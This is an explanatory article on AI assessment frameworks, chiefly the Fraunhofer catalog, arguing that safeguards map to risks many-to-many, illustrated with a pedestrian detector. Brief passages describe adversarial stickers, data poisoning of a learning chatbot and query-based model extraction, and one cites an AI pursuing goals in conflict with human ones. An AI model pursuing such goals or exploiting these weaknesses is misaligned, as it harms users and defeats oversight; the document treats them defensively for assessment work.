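# Why AI safeguards cannot be matched one-to-one to risks, and how assessment frameworks cross-reference them

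## How an AI assessment divides risks and records measures

An AI assessment is a structured examination of whether an AI system meets stated requirements, such as treating people fairly, working reliably or withstanding attack. Both developers and outside assessors carry out these assessments. Two related terms, audit and certification, come from product regulation. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) defines an audit as testing whether a product, service or process meets certain requirements, and a certification as a third party's assurance that it does.

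Nobody can test "trustworthiness" as a whole, so people who design assessments split it into headings, list risks under each heading and ask developers what they have done about them. Real systems rarely have one measure for each risk, although this layout suggests they do. One measure often lowers several risks, sometimes raises another, and may achieve little until a further measure is in place. Developers therefore need a way to record measures that belong under more than one heading, and auditors need a way to check the record.

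Software that detects pedestrians in a car's camera images illustrates the basic terms. The harm is the car hitting someone. A risk source is a possible cause of harm, such as training data with too few pictures of people half hidden behind parked vans. The risk is the possibility of that harm, judged by how likely and how severe it is. A measure is anything people do to lower a risk or to show by testing that it is under control; other writers call measures mitigations, safeguards, controls or defences. Adding pictures of half-hidden people to the training data is a measure, and so is testing the finished detector on a fresh set of such pictures. A criterion is a condition, measurable if possible, that shows whether a risk has been lowered enough. An illustrative criterion would require the detector to find 99 of every 100 pedestrians who are no more than half hidden. Residual risk is what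 remains after the measures, which here is the risk to the one pedestrian in 100 the detector may still miss and to anyone more than half hidden, whom the criterion does not cover.

### The Fraunhofer catalog

The AI Assessment Catalog of Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute for AI and data analysis, is one of the most detailed frameworks of this kind. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) sets it out over about 160 pages. Its ten authors work at the institute and the University of Bonn, and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia supported the project, according to the institute's web page, *AI Assessment Catalog*.

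In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for AI, and in April 2021 the Commission proposed the law that became the EU AI Act, with compulsory conformity assessments for high-risk systems. The requirements in both were general, and most of the technical standards meant to make them precise were still missing. Poretschkin and colleagues therefore wanted to give developers a procedure for building and documenting a trustworthy system, and assessors a procedure for examining one.

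The catalog covers systems based on machine learning and concentrates on the risks that machine learning creates or worsens. It leaves code quality and hardware security to existing standards. For example, if a car's detector correctly spots a person running into the road but the car is too close to stop, the catalog's safety chapter does not cover the collision, because the AI did not malfunction.

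The January 2023 English text is a translation of a German original from July 2021. No newer edition seems to exist. In *Trustworthy AI Operations*, a white paper from the same institute, Fink, Helmer and colleagues (2026) still cite the 2021 catalog, with its six dimensions and, by their count, more than 200 criteria. Newer works supplement the catalog. In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) extended the method to applications built on large general-purpose models.

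The MISSION KI standard of November 2025, a voluntary German scheme for AI systems that fall below the EU's high-risk threshold, is more closely related to the catalog. Fraunhofer IAIS helped develop it, according to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), a press release from another partner. Earlier that year, Fraunhofer IAIS's *Künstliche Intelligenz vertrauenswürdig und zuverlässig gestalten* (2025) announced that the initiative builds on the catalog and continues its work. According to OECD's *MISSION KI*, an entry in a public list of AI tools, the catalog is one of three main sources for the test criteria, and the new scheme also begins by rating how much protection each heading needs. Unlike the catalog, it has grades from A to D and a pass mark.

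### Dimensions, risk areas and the rating that selects them

Poretschkin and colleagues call their top-level headings dimensions. Each dimension contains risk areas, which are groups of related risks that an assessor examines together. The catalog has 19 risk areas in all, and the letters in brackets are its abbreviations for them.

| Dimension | Risk areas |
|---|---|
| Fairness (FN) | Fairness (FN); control of dynamics (CD) |
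| Autonomy and control (AC) | Division of tasks between people and the AI application (TD); information and empowerment of users and affected persons (IE) |
| Transparency (TR) | Transparency for users and affected persons (UA); transparency for experts (EX); auditability (AU); control of dynamics (CD) |
| Reliability (RE) | Reliability in standard cases (SC); robustness (RO); intercepting errors at model level (IM); uncertainty estimation (UE); control of dynamics (CD) |
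| Safety and security (S) | Functional safety (FS); integrity and availability (IA); control of dynamics (CD) |
| Data protection (DP) | Personal data (PD); business-relevant information (BI); control of dynamics (CD) |

"Control of dynamics", which recurs in five of the six, concerns change after a system goes into service. Real conditions may come to differ from the training data, as when electric scooters become common in a city, or a model that keeps learning may learn unwanted behavior.

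In the catalog's method, a risk area groups related risks that similar measures can reduce. A measure that helps against one risk should therefore help against others in the same area. It can also help in other areas, and the boundaries are least clear between reliability and safety.

Few systems need all 19 examinations. Before looking at any risk area, the developer rates each dimension's protection requirement as low, medium or high, according to the damage that a malfunction or a breach of requirements could cause. The idea comes from *IT-Grundschutz*, the German government's baseline scheme for IT security. The assessor examines every risk area in a dimension rated medium or high, and normally skips a dimension rated low.

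Poretschkin and colleagues make an exception for reliability, which cannot be rated low. They reason that if a system's wrong outputs did no significant damage, a generator of random outputs could replace it, and assessing it would have little point.

Pedestrian detection in an autonomous vehicle rates high for both reliability and safety and security, because a wrong prediction can injure someone. A robot vacuum cleaner that fails to notice obstacles rates medium for reliability. For fairness, pedestrian detection seems to need at least a medium rating. The low category is only for systems that process no personal data revealing characteristics such as age, gender, ethnic origin or disability, and pictures of people in the street reveal much of this. A mistaken "low" removes a dimension from the assessment before anyone has listed its risks, so the developer must justify the rating in writing.

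### From risks to criteria, and from measures back to an argument

The assessment has two phases. The first turns general concerns into something an assessor can check. Within each risk area, the developer identifies the risks relevant to the system and its setting, and estimates the possible damage. The developer then sets objectives, which describe when the residual risk is acceptable, and turns them into criteria, where possible by choosing a metric and a target interval, the range into which the metric's value must fall.

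In the robustness area, for example, the developer of the pedestrian detector lists the disturbances that could affect the camera images, such as sensor noise, bad weather or adversarial examples, which are inputs with slight alterations that cause large errors. For each disturbance, the developer estimates how often it will occur, how strong it will be and what could follow from a missed pedestrian. These estimates lead to an application boundary, which is the level of disturbance up to which the detector must still give the right answer. Poretschkin and colleagues suggest measuring this boundary by the degree of occlusion, meaning how much of the pedestrian is hidden [RE-R-RO-CR-01]. The target detection rate may be higher for lightly hidden pedestrians than for heavily hidden ones.

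The catalog deliberately sets no pass marks, because a threshold that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. Its example is the BLEU score, which compares a machine translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. A German standardization roadmap recommends at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. Leaving the targets open is reasonable, but a met criterion is then only as meaningful as its target, so a reader of the finished assessment has to look at both the result and the target.

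In the second phase, the developer records the measures taken in each risk area, then argues in an "overall assessment" that, given these measures and the test results, the system meets the criteria. The developer also records any gaps. Each gap is included in a summary of the dimension and then in a final judgement across all six dimensions, rather than automatically failing the system.

Developers need not adopt every measure in the catalog, which would usually be neither feasible nor proportionate, and they may add their own. They must show that the measures in each risk area are "sufficient when considered together" to reduce the relevant risks to an acceptable level. Poretschkin and colleagues do not require any single measure to deal with a risk on its own.

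### Where measures apply and what counts as evidence

Within a risk area, the catalog sorts measures by the place where they take effect. There are four such places, and the pedestrian detector has work to do in all of them:

- **Data.** The developer checks that the training and test images cover the streets, weather and people the car will meet, and that the labels are correct.
- **AI component.** This is the trained model together with its own pre-processing and post-processing. Measures here include the choice of model, the training method and the search for weaknesses. In one example from the catalog, a program that was supposed to recognise ships turned out to rely on the wave pattern in the water, and the remedy was to retrain it on pictures with more varied waves.
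- **Embedding.** This is the conventional software and hardware around the AI component. It can report a broken camera, compare the current output with that of earlier frames, or make the car brake when the detector becomes too uncertain.
- **Operation.** Once the car is on the road, the developer monitors performance, looks out for drift and retrains the model when necessary.

Some categories in the catalog have no measures. For control of dynamics under reliability, for example, all three measures belong to operation, and there are none for data, AI component or embedding.

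Because the catalog sorts measures first by dimension and only then by place, each of its six dimensions has its own data measures, and a developer who wants to know whether the data are in order has to consult all six. Brajovic and colleagues call the catalog the most comprehensive guideline they know of, but they also find that its size can make it cumbersome. They propose documentation cards that follow the course of development instead, from use case to data, model and operation. These cards suit an engineer who is collecting images, but they are less convenient for an assessor with a question about fairness, who has to look for the answer on several cards.

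The catalog also specifies the kind of evidence the developer must supply for each measure. Documentation, marked "Do", must let a competent outsider understand why the measure works. A test report, marked "Te", describes the set-up, the data and the results. A process description, marked "Pr", sets out the steps people will follow during operation, such as a schedule for checking the model against new images. Many measures require more than one kind of evidence. A system can receive a positive assessment before it goes into service, so a process need not be running yet. At that stage the assessor mainly judges whether the plan would be good enough, and only a later assessment can establish whether people follow it.

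Every criterion and measure has an identifier that runs from general to specific. In [S-R-FS-ME-05], S stands for the safety and security dimension, R marks a risk area, FS is functional safety, ME means measure (a criterion would have CR), and 05 is the sequence number. This measure covers intercepting harmful input data. The developer must document which methods in the embedding detect dangerous inputs, for instance by measuring defective pixels in a camera image, show with suitable tests that they work, and explain how far they help to fulfil criterion [S-R-FS-CR-04].

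The identifier assigns a measure to one dimension and one risk area, even if its effects reach further. A developer may still refer from one area to documentation in another. The system also depends on each measure having its own identifier. In the English edition, [DP-R-BI-ME-08] stands for two different measures, one on federated learning (training a model across separate data stores) and one on storing and deleting data, so a reference to that identifier alone is ambiguous.

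### Why assessors would like one measure per risk

In a one-to-one mapping, each measure would address exactly one risk, and each risk would have exactly one measure. This would make a long technical file easier to sign off.

Matching each risk to a single measure is appealing largely because it makes responsibility clear. If the only measure against missing half-hidden pedestrians is a better set of training images, the team that collects the images is responsible for that risk. When the detector misses someone, the manufacturer knows which team to ask, and no other team can say it was relying on that one.

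If each risk had exactly one matching measure, the assessor would only need a checklist with a row for each risk, and an empty cell would show that a measure was missing. Brajovic and colleagues point out that technical standards exist partly to give auditors clear specifications to check against, and a checklist with one entry per row would be very clear.

A one-to-one mapping also simplifies traceability, the ability to follow a claim about a risk to the measure and the test that support it, and back again. Each claim leads to one measure and one test. An auditor who doubts the claim about hidden pedestrians needs only one test report, and an engineer who replaces the training images next year knows which single claim to recheck.

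The catalog comes closest to such a list in its chapter on functional safety, where the developer draws up a table that matches each area of possible faults with at least one response, such as handing control to the driver [S-R-FS-CR-03]. But a fault area may have several responses, and the same response may serve several areas.

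## Why one measure rarely matches one risk

A developer can check for a one-to-one mapping by drawing a table with measures as rows and risks as columns, and marking a cell wherever the measure lowers the risk. The marks can form four patterns:

| Mapping | Marks per row (risks per measure) | Marks per column (measures per risk) |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Exactly one in every row | Exactly one in every column |
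| One-to-many | Several in at least one row | Exactly one in every column |
| Many-to-one | Exactly one in every row | Several in at least one column |
| Many-to-many | Several in at least one row | Several in at least one column |

An empty column is a risk that no listed measure addresses, and an empty row is a measure that addresses none of the listed risks. A one-to-one mapping has exactly one mark in every row and column, so it needs as many measures as risks. Adding a single mark makes the mapping many-to-many, because one measure then addresses two risks and one risk has two measures.

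### Three measures for pedestrian detection

Suppose the developer of the pedestrian detector takes three measures from the Fraunhofer catalog.

The developer first adds copies of existing training images with noise (added grain) or occlusion (part of each person covered), so that the model learns to recognize people in poor images. The catalog lists this measure under robustness [RE-R-RO-ME-02, RE-R-RO-ME-04].

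The next measure is the domain check, which detects inputs outside the intended domain. It warns when an image is unlike anything the pedestrian detector can be expected to handle, such as one taken in a dust storm. The catalog has a separate risk area for this, intercepting errors at model level.

The last measure is a stop function that halts the car. Poretschkin and colleagues require one whenever safety and security has a high protection requirement. It must take priority over all other functions and stay active until someone explicitly resets it [S-R-FS-ME-12]. In this example, either a safety driver or a warning from the domain check can trigger it.

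The developer is concerned about three risks and measures each in its own unit:

- Errors on corrupted input: pedestrians missed without a warning, per 1,000 pedestrians in noisy or partly blocked images. The starting value is 80.
- Worse recognition of some groups, in this case children: additional children missed per 1,000, compared with adults. The starting value is 30.
- Accidents after a malfunction: collisions per 10 million kilometers. The starting value is 20.

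The numbers in this example are invented. The table shows the change when the developer adds one measure to a car that has none of the three.

| Measure | Errors on corrupted input (80) | Worse recognition of children (30) | Accidents after a malfunction (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy and occluded training images | −40 | −10 | −6 |
| Domain check | −20 | 0 | 0 alone, −7 if the car has a stop function |
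| Stop function | 0 | 0 | −8 |

The new training images lower all three risks. They halve the errors on corrupted input, as intended. They also help children more than adults, because children are shorter and parked cars hide them more often. Because the detector misses fewer people, it also causes fewer accidents.

The domain check gives a warning on some of the worst images, so fewer misses go unnoticed, but it does not help the car recognize people. The warning prevents an accident only if a stop function acts on it.

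The stop function comes closest to addressing only one risk, because it prevents accidents but does not change the detector's mistakes. It still does not match accidents one-to-one, because the other two measures also lower that risk. Only the training images reduce the risk of worse recognition of children, but they also lower both other risks. The mapping is many-to-many, with six of the table's nine cells marked, counting the one that depends on the stop function.

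The numbers in a column cannot be added up, because one measure can change the effect of another. The domain check alone prevents no accidents and the stop function alone prevents 8, but together they prevent 15. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is called the interaction, here +7. Interactions can also be negative. The training images alone lower errors on corrupted input by 40 and the domain check alone by 20, but together they might lower them by 52 instead of 60, an interaction of −8, because the retrained model handles some images that would otherwise have set off a warning.

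Poretschkin and colleagues allow for the first kind of dependence. They require the developer to pair every type of input that a domain check is meant to catch with at least one response, as is done with faults in functional safety [RE-R-IM-CR-02].

### Four reasons the mapping breaks down

There are four general reasons to expect the same pattern in most AI systems, even if the numbers in the example were chosen to make the point.

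Several risks can share one source. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogs risk sources and measures for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do a broad range of tasks, such as large language models. According to one entry, poor quality control during data collection can let in data that an attacker has planted, data that breaks copyright law, and test questions that make later test results unreliable. A developer who improves quality control therefore reduces a security risk, a legal risk and a reliability risk. Most risks also have several sources. A self-driving car may miss a pedestrian because of a dirty lens, a wrong label in the training data or low sun, and no single measure removes all of these causes.

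Measures act on parts of a system, and one part can affect several risks. A stop function acts on the brakes, whatever went wrong beforehand. Changing the training data affects everything the model learns from it. Gipiškis and colleagues describe how synthetic data, which developers generate rather than collect, can add examples of a minority group to reduce bias and can help to mask sensitive records. They list this measure under model development, although bias and privacy have their own headings elsewhere in the catalog. They also list a technique for making a model "forget" specific information, which can protect privacy and reduce copyrighted or harmful content. Similarly, in the Fraunhofer catalog, combining several models that use different sensors makes recognition more robust, and disagreement between the models is a sign that the output is unreliable [RE-R-IM-ME-03].

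Some measures are broader still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, lists methods in a table, such as if-then commitments, in which developers commit to managing risks as their models become more capable. According to a note under the table, these methods should work against many types of risk at once, including malicious use, malfunctions and risks to society as a whole.

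Risk categories mix causes, consequences and points of intervention. In the Fraunhofer catalog, robustness concerns a cause of failure (disturbed or manipulated input), functional safety concerns a consequence (injury or property damage), and intercepting errors at model level is named after an intervention. If a car's AI misses a pedestrian in thick fog and the car hits them, the accident belongs under all three headings, because the fog disturbed the image, the collision caused an injury, and a domain check could have intercepted the error. A measure that prevents this accident gets a mark under each heading, although it prevents only one event. The overlap is not necessarily a flaw, because an assessor has good reason to ask about the cause, the injury and the missed chance to intervene.

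The effect of a measure depends on its context and on other measures. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a developer who adds training images that are all rotated by 90 degrees. The model may learn to handle that rotation but still fail at 45 degrees. In another of their examples, a car becomes too uncertain about where an object is. It can carry on briefly if the last known distance was large for its speed, but should otherwise brake at once [S-R-FS-ME-07]. Under Gipiškis and colleagues' definition, a measure may work alone or together with others. They add that some measures are themselves sources of risk.

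Shared sources, measures with broad effects and overlapping categories tend to put several marks in a row. Risks with several sources, and measures that depend on each other, put several marks in a column. A one-to-one mapping would still hold in a system where every risk had its own single source and every measure removed only that source and worked without the others. A small program with one narrow task might come close to this, but a car that has to recognize people in traffic will not.

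### Can a different list of risks restore it?

A defender of one-to-one mapping could blame the list of risks rather than the system, and propose splitting any categories that are too coarse.

Suppose the developer splits accidents according to whether they follow a corrupted image, a failure to recognize a child, or an unfamiliar scene. The stop function helps against all three, so it now has three marks instead of one and is further from matching a single risk. Splitting does give the developer useful information, for example that the domain check does little when the car fails to recognize a child in a clear image. But each split adds marks for every measure that acts on the whole of the old category.

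A developer can guarantee a one-to-one mapping by splitting risks until each one is defined as "whatever this measure prevents". The list of risks then becomes a copy of the list of measures, and it leaves out any danger that nobody has a measure against.

Merging fails because it hides useful information. If the developer combines all three risks into "harm to pedestrians", the mapping is many-to-one because all three measures address that risk. Combining the measures into a single "safety program" makes the mapping one-to-one, but it no longer shows that better recognition of children depends entirely on one set of training images. To measure the merged risk in a single unit, the developer would also have to decide how many missed pedestrians count as much as one collision.

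The catalog groups risks into areas by whether similar measures can reduce them, which is a moderate form of merging. This works well within an area. For example, noise, rain and occlusion can all be training problems, so the developer can address them in one argument without matching each to its own measure.

The grouping helps less across dimensions, because the catalog first divides risks into dimensions and then groups them by similar measures only within each one. Control of dynamics therefore appears five times, although watching for changes during operation is much the same activity for fairness as for reliability. Likewise, the noisy and occluded training images are listed under robustness, although they also improve fairness for children. Grouping reduces the number of links an assessor must follow, but links between dimensions remain.

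The most practical proposal is to keep the categories and put each measure in the one where it has its main effect. The training images would go under corrupted input, where they remove half the errors, and the stop function would go under accidents. The domain check is harder to place because its main effect depends on whether the developer also installed a stop function. Without a stop function, the check affects only corrupted input, but with one it also cuts accidents from 12 to 5, which is a proportionally larger and probably more important effect.

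If the domain check is listed only under accidents, the column for worse recognition of children is empty. An assessor would conclude that the developer had done nothing about that problem, although the recognition gap has shrunk by a third.

The three risks can each be given a separate measure in only one way: the training images for children, the domain check for corrupted input, and the stop function for accidents. This checklist is misleading because it looks complete, although every entry in it is true. An engineer who relied on it and later removed the noisy images to save training time would recheck only the recognition of children, even though errors on corrupted input and accidents could also increase.

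A measure's main effect is still useful for deciding where to keep its documentation, and the catalog's identifiers work this way. Clear responsibility, the main attraction of a one-to-one mapping, is also possible when a measure addresses several risks. For example, one team can be responsible for the training images even if three claims about the car depend on them.

### What large inventories of measures contain

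The catalog is one framework, and its structure might be unusual. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider sample. The team, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, extracted 831 measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including government guidance, research reports and a proposed Californian law.

They also recorded whether each document links its measures to risks. Seven documents do so explicitly. One of these, for instance, links a system for validating an AI's alignment to the risk that the AI pursues goals in conflict with human ones. Two documents do so only implicitly, by mentioning a risk in the description of a measure, and four make no link at all. Of the 831 measures, 539 (65 percent) come from the seven documents with explicit links, 221 from the two with implicit links, and 71 from the four with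 none.

Saeri and colleagues nevertheless report that many of the measures are listed without a specific risk, though they don't say how many. Evidently, a document can include an explicit link in one part without linking every measure to a risk. An earlier report on the same scan, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), explains that this matters because an organization worried about misinformation probably needs different measures from one worried about dangerous capabilities. Without a named risk, neither organization can tell which measures are relevant.

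Some measures are general by nature. A channel for employees to report safety concerns, for example, may reveal a biased model, a security hole or a falsified test, so listing a single risk for it would make the record tidier but less accurate. In other cases, the writers may list no risk for a measure because they left out something they knew, and the missing risk can be added.

Saeri and colleagues also tried several ways of sorting the measures, including by the risk they address. The scheme that fitted the largest share combined two others, sorting measures by the stage of the system's life at which they apply and by whether they target the technology or people's behavior. It had 23 subcategories and fitted 815 measures, or 98 percent. This is fairly weak evidence that measures belong more naturally to parts of a system than to risks, since nobody can sort a measure by risk if its source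 doesn't mention one.

Even the rows of a measure-by-risk table are hard to define. Saeri and colleagues found that the two largest subcategories, testing and auditing (127 measures) and risk management (125), both overlap with several others. Under risk management, the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists activities as different as a formal method for analyzing hazards and updated checks on suppliers when an organization buys generative AI. "Red teaming", in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, can also refer to many different methods, so two developers who both list it may have done quite different things.

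Both reports call for a map from measures to risks, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative singles out the catalog by Gipiškis and colleagues as a promising start. It links risk sources to measures, but not one-to-one. Gipiškis and colleagues write that some items may belong in several categories and that some categories overlap. Model evaluations, for example, can take place both during development and after deployment. They offer their headings as a search aid and let readers choose a classification that suits them.

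Neither inventory contains the numbers needed for a table like the one for the pedestrian detector. Gipiškis and colleagues describe each measure but deliberately leave out when to use it. Saeri and colleagues did not assess how effective the measures are or how they interact. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists as a research subject how different organizations' measures "reinforce, substitute, or undermine" one another. At present, a developer has to measure these effects on the system in question.

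### Responses to actual failures

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines what people reportedly did after AI incidents, whereas inventories record what people recommend. The study used 9,705 records, each with one news article, from three public incident databases. A language model extracted the responses and gave each record up to five labels from a list of 32 response types. In total, 6,893 records received 23,994 labels, an average of about 3.5 per labelled record.

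On this evidence, a failure does not usually have just one response. The average is only a rough guide, however, because labels do not correspond exactly to measures. The 32 types include lawsuits, fines and plain denial, which do not fix a system. A single decision can also receive several labels because, as Popchanovska and colleagues note, it may be a governance commitment, a technical restriction and a transparency measure at once. On the other hand, companies make many repairs that never reach the news.

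People also disagree about which labels apply. When two annotators independently labeled 300 of the records, they chose identical sets for only 81, or 27 percent. Of all the labels that either annotator used across the sample, 66 percent were used by both for the same record. The annotators had only the names of the 32 types, without definitions, so a better guide might have increased their agreement. Still, the result suggests that two assessors may fill in the same table differently.

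Popchanovska and colleagues recorded what news articles reported, including promises that companies may not have kept. Despite its title, the study therefore does not establish which responses worked.

They also followed five groups of incidents from the failure to the response, and one has the same structure as the pedestrian example. The technology news site CNET published articles written by AI. Some contained factual errors, and some repeated other publishers' wording without credit. CNET eventually corrected more than half of the articles, which dealt with the errors. Its parent company also paused AI-written articles at CNET and other sites, which stopped new cases of both problems while the pause lasted. CNET told its staff in January that it would stop using AI for articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again.

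## Where reliability, safety and security overlap

Engineers use "reliable", "safe" and "secure" for three different properties, although the words can overlap in everyday speech. An assessor who confuses them may look for evidence in the wrong chapter.

### Three properties and one accident

*A Comprehensive Framework for Ensuring the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Brunner, Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues, 2023) defines reliability as a system's ability to perform its intended functions consistently, and robustness as its ability to keep performing when something disturbs it. The framework, developed at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, builds on the Fraunhofer catalog, in which robustness is one part of reliability.

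Functional safety protects the outside world from the system, so that a malfunction does not expose people or property to an unacceptable risk. Poretschkin and colleagues give the airbag as a typical safety measure. It does not prevent the failure, but it protects the passengers from the result.

Security protects the system from the outside world. IT security traditionally has three goals: confidentiality (nobody sees data without permission), integrity (nobody makes unauthorized or unintended changes) and availability (the system works when people need it). The catalog covers integrity and availability under safety and security, and confidentiality mainly under data protection.

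A system can have one of these properties without the others. A car that stops at every shadow is unreliable, though it may never hurt a pedestrian. A detector that rarely errs in normal traffic may fail whenever someone holds up a specially printed pattern, which makes it reliable in ordinary use but insecure. A perfectly encrypted model can still be bad at recognizing people.

An accident usually involves more than one of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car meets 10,000 pedestrians in fog and the detector misses 100. In 80 of those 100 cases the domain check gives a warning and the stop function halts the car. In the other 20 nothing intervenes, and the car hits 4 people, because the rest get out of the way. The share of encounters that end in a collision is the product of three factors:

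100/10,000 × 20/100 × 4/20 = 4/10,000

The first factor measures reliability. The last factor belongs to functional safety, and driving more slowly would reduce it. The middle factor belongs to both, because the AI component gives the warning and the embedding carries out the stop. Halving any one of the three factors would save two of the four people.

Security matters because an attacker can change the first factor at will. A weakness that random noise would expose once in a million images hardly affects the detector's reliability, but an attacker who knows about it can exploit it every time. How often a disturbance occurs in normal traffic is therefore a poor guide to how often an attacker will cause it. Poretschkin and colleagues tell developers to assume that breaches of integrity or availability will be frequent, particularly when an attacker can automate them with a script [S-R-IA-CR-01].

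### How the catalog divides the work

The catalog separates measures mainly by where they apply. Those under reliability concern the AI component, while those under safety and security mostly concern the system around it.

Both sides of this line include ways to detect problems. Conventional software in the embedding can detect that a camera has stopped working. It usually cannot detect that someone is speaking to a voice assistant in an unsupported language, and the assistant might mistake the words for a product order. Detecting this requires a check on the model itself, so the check belongs under reliability.

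Functional safety deals with the consequences of malfunctions. The developer has already analyzed many of the causes under reliability and can reuse those estimates of likelihood and damage [S-R-FS-RI-01]. The new analysis covers what can go wrong in the software around the AI component, including foreseeable misuse and unexpected starts. In one of the catalog's examples, an object detector produces so many detections that the rest of the software cannot process them in time.

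Safety measures are most useful where better recognition cannot remove the whole risk. Poretschkin and colleagues describe a device whose camera does not recognize glass as an obstacle. Pressure sensors can stop the device when it meets resistance. They do not make its recognition of glass more reliable, but they limit the damage it does.

The same attack can call for both reliability measures and safety and security measures. If someone holds a photograph in front of a face recognition system, the AI component can check for blinking, which counts as a reliability measure. An infrared camera or a lidar (a laser distance sensor) can also detect the flat photograph, and counts as a safety and security measure.

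The division by place has exceptions. Under functional safety, the developer must also explain how the AI component helps prevent accidents, for example because it was penalized for accidents during training [S-R-FS-ME-03]. Under reliability, the developer must also test robustness after installing the AI component in its embedding [RE-R-RO-ME-06].

Brunner and colleagues keep the catalog's six dimensions but group some topics differently. They treat detecting and intercepting errors as an objective of robustness, whereas the catalog makes it a separate risk area. They also cover data in its own section before the six dimensions and treat control of dynamics as an issue that affects all six. The same domain check can therefore appear under different headings in two closely related frameworks.

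### Fog on a camera

A developer has to decide how much fog the detector should handle before placing fog in the catalog. Suppose the developer sets the application boundary at a visibility of 50 meters.

In lighter fog, the detector should still recognize people, and any failure to do so is a robustness problem. In thicker fog, the developer expects the detector to fail, and the domain check, which also comes under reliability, should detect that the fog is too thick. The car's response, such as slowing down or stopping, belongs to functional safety. If damp has left the camera with dead pixels, conventional software can detect the fault, and both detection and response then belong to functional safety.

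Poretschkin and colleagues acknowledge that the change from robust behavior to failure can be gradual, but the developer still has to set a boundary. Moving it from 50 to 100 meters means the detector no longer has to recognize people when visibility is between those two distances. Its robustness score will probably rise without any change to the model, while the car stops more often. An assessor therefore needs to read the robustness score together with the boundary. The catalog makes this manipulation harder by requiring the developer to consider the safety risks when setting the boundary [RE-R-RO-RI-01].

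### An image manipulated by an attacker

A sticker on a pedestrian's coat can prevent a detector from recognizing the pedestrian. Poretschkin and colleagues classify this attack by its cause and so place it under reliability, although it seems to belong under security. The sticker works only because of a weakness in the model, which exists whether or not anyone exploits it. A developer can reduce this weakness by training the model on manipulated images.

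An attacker also needs an opportunity, which security measures can remove. Attackers are more likely to succeed the more they know about a model, so the developer can encrypt its weights (the numbers it learned in training), restrict access to them and limit how many queries each user can send. If the weights leak, the developer can retrain the model or return to an earlier version, which makes the stolen copy less useful. These measures make an attack harder to prepare but do not fix the underlying weakness in the model.

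Because of this placement, an assessor who reads only the catalog's chapter on the integrity and availability risk area will find encryption, malware protection and access rights, but not the training that makes the model harder to fool. The chapter's part on the AI component contains no measures, only references to data protection and reliability.

Placing manipulated images under security would have the opposite drawback, because the developer might look for attackers and forget that a dirty lens or an odd shadow could trigger a similar error by chance. The catalog's choice seems better for an engineer who has to repair the model.

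### A chatbot spoiled by its users

In the catalog's next case, a chatbot that keeps learning from its conversations starts to swear after users send it large numbers of swear words. The case resembles Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages in 2016.

Poretschkin and colleagues classify the change in the chatbot as a loss of availability because the service no longer exists in its original form and quality. By the usual standard of IT security, the chatbot is still available, since it replies promptly. They also treat the change as an example of data poisoning, a threat to integrity in which people manipulate what a model learns from. The underlying cause, a model that gets worse as it learns, is a matter of reliability.

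Each heading has its own measures. Under reliability, the developer tests every newly trained version on both old and new data [RE-R-CD-ME-01]. Under security, the developer limits the number of messages per user and keeps backups to restore the last good version quickly. The same users can spoil the restored version too unless the developer also improves how the chatbot learns or tightens the message limits.

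Tay's best-known harm, insulting users, is hard to place in the catalog. The availability measures concern losses to the operator. For damage to users, the catalog refers the developer to functional safety, which covers injury and property damage, and to intercepting errors at model level, which also covers financial damage. An insulted user has suffered none of these. The fairness dimension may help if the insults target an ethnic group, but an assessor who follows only the references between reliability and security could miss the harm.

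The case also shows why it is hard to sort events by intent. Some users may have planned to ruin the chatbot, while others were only joking. Their messages look alike in the logs and have the same effect on the model.

### Encryption, and who has to ask about it

Encryption protects personal data from thieves and hides a model's details from potential attackers, so it serves both data protection and security. To avoid listing it twice, Poretschkin and colleagues place conventional confidentiality measures such as encryption under integrity and availability [S-R-IA-ME-03], and the data protection chapter refers back to them.

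That chapter focuses on problems that machine learning makes worse. Models can link data that nobody had linked before. For example, typing rhythm can identify a person with 95 percent certainty, so a file of keystrokes without names may still be personal data. Attackers can also reconstruct training data, or the model itself, with carefully chosen queries. Encrypted storage does not prevent this, because attackers get the information from the model's normal answers. For this reason, Poretschkin and colleagues give data protection its own dimension, although confidentiality is a traditional goal of IT security.

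Listing encryption under only one of two dimensions can cause trouble when their ratings differ. Consider software that sorts old patient letters for a hospital archive. Safety and security might rate low, because a clerk would only have to refile some letters if the software malfunctioned. Data protection rates high, because the letters contain medical details. The assessor can then skip the safety and security chapter, which is the one that contains encryption.

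The developer must still describe under data protection how the system protects stored personal data from cyberattacks [DP-R-PD-ME-10]. Because nobody has filled in the security chapter, the developer can't refer to it and has to supply the evidence under data protection instead.

### When a low safety rating is not enough to skip the chapter

To prevent this kind of gap, the catalog explicitly requires a developer who rates safety and security as low to still examine functional safety if the measures for intercepting errors at the model level relate to it.

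The two rating scales make such cases likely. An application that can cause at most medium financial damage rates medium for reliability if the damage comes from errors, but low for safety and security if it comes from malfunctions. A robot vacuum cleaner that can only scratch furniture could therefore rate medium for reliability and low for safety and security.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner has a check that recognizes unfamiliar surroundings and then switches the machine off. Recognizing the surroundings comes under reliability, which an assessor can never skip, but switching off is a response and comes under functional safety. Without the special rule, the assessor would examine whether the check recognizes unfamiliar surroundings but not whether the machine then stops. As with the pedestrian detector, detection is of little use without the response.

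The rule covers only functional safety, so an assessment can leave integrity and availability unexamined. It also applies only if the developer has taken a relevant measure. It does not apply to a developer who installs no check for unfamiliar surroundings, although the reliability chapter requires the developer to justify leaving the check out [RE-R-IM-RI-01].

### Accident and attack in Article 15 of the EU AI Act

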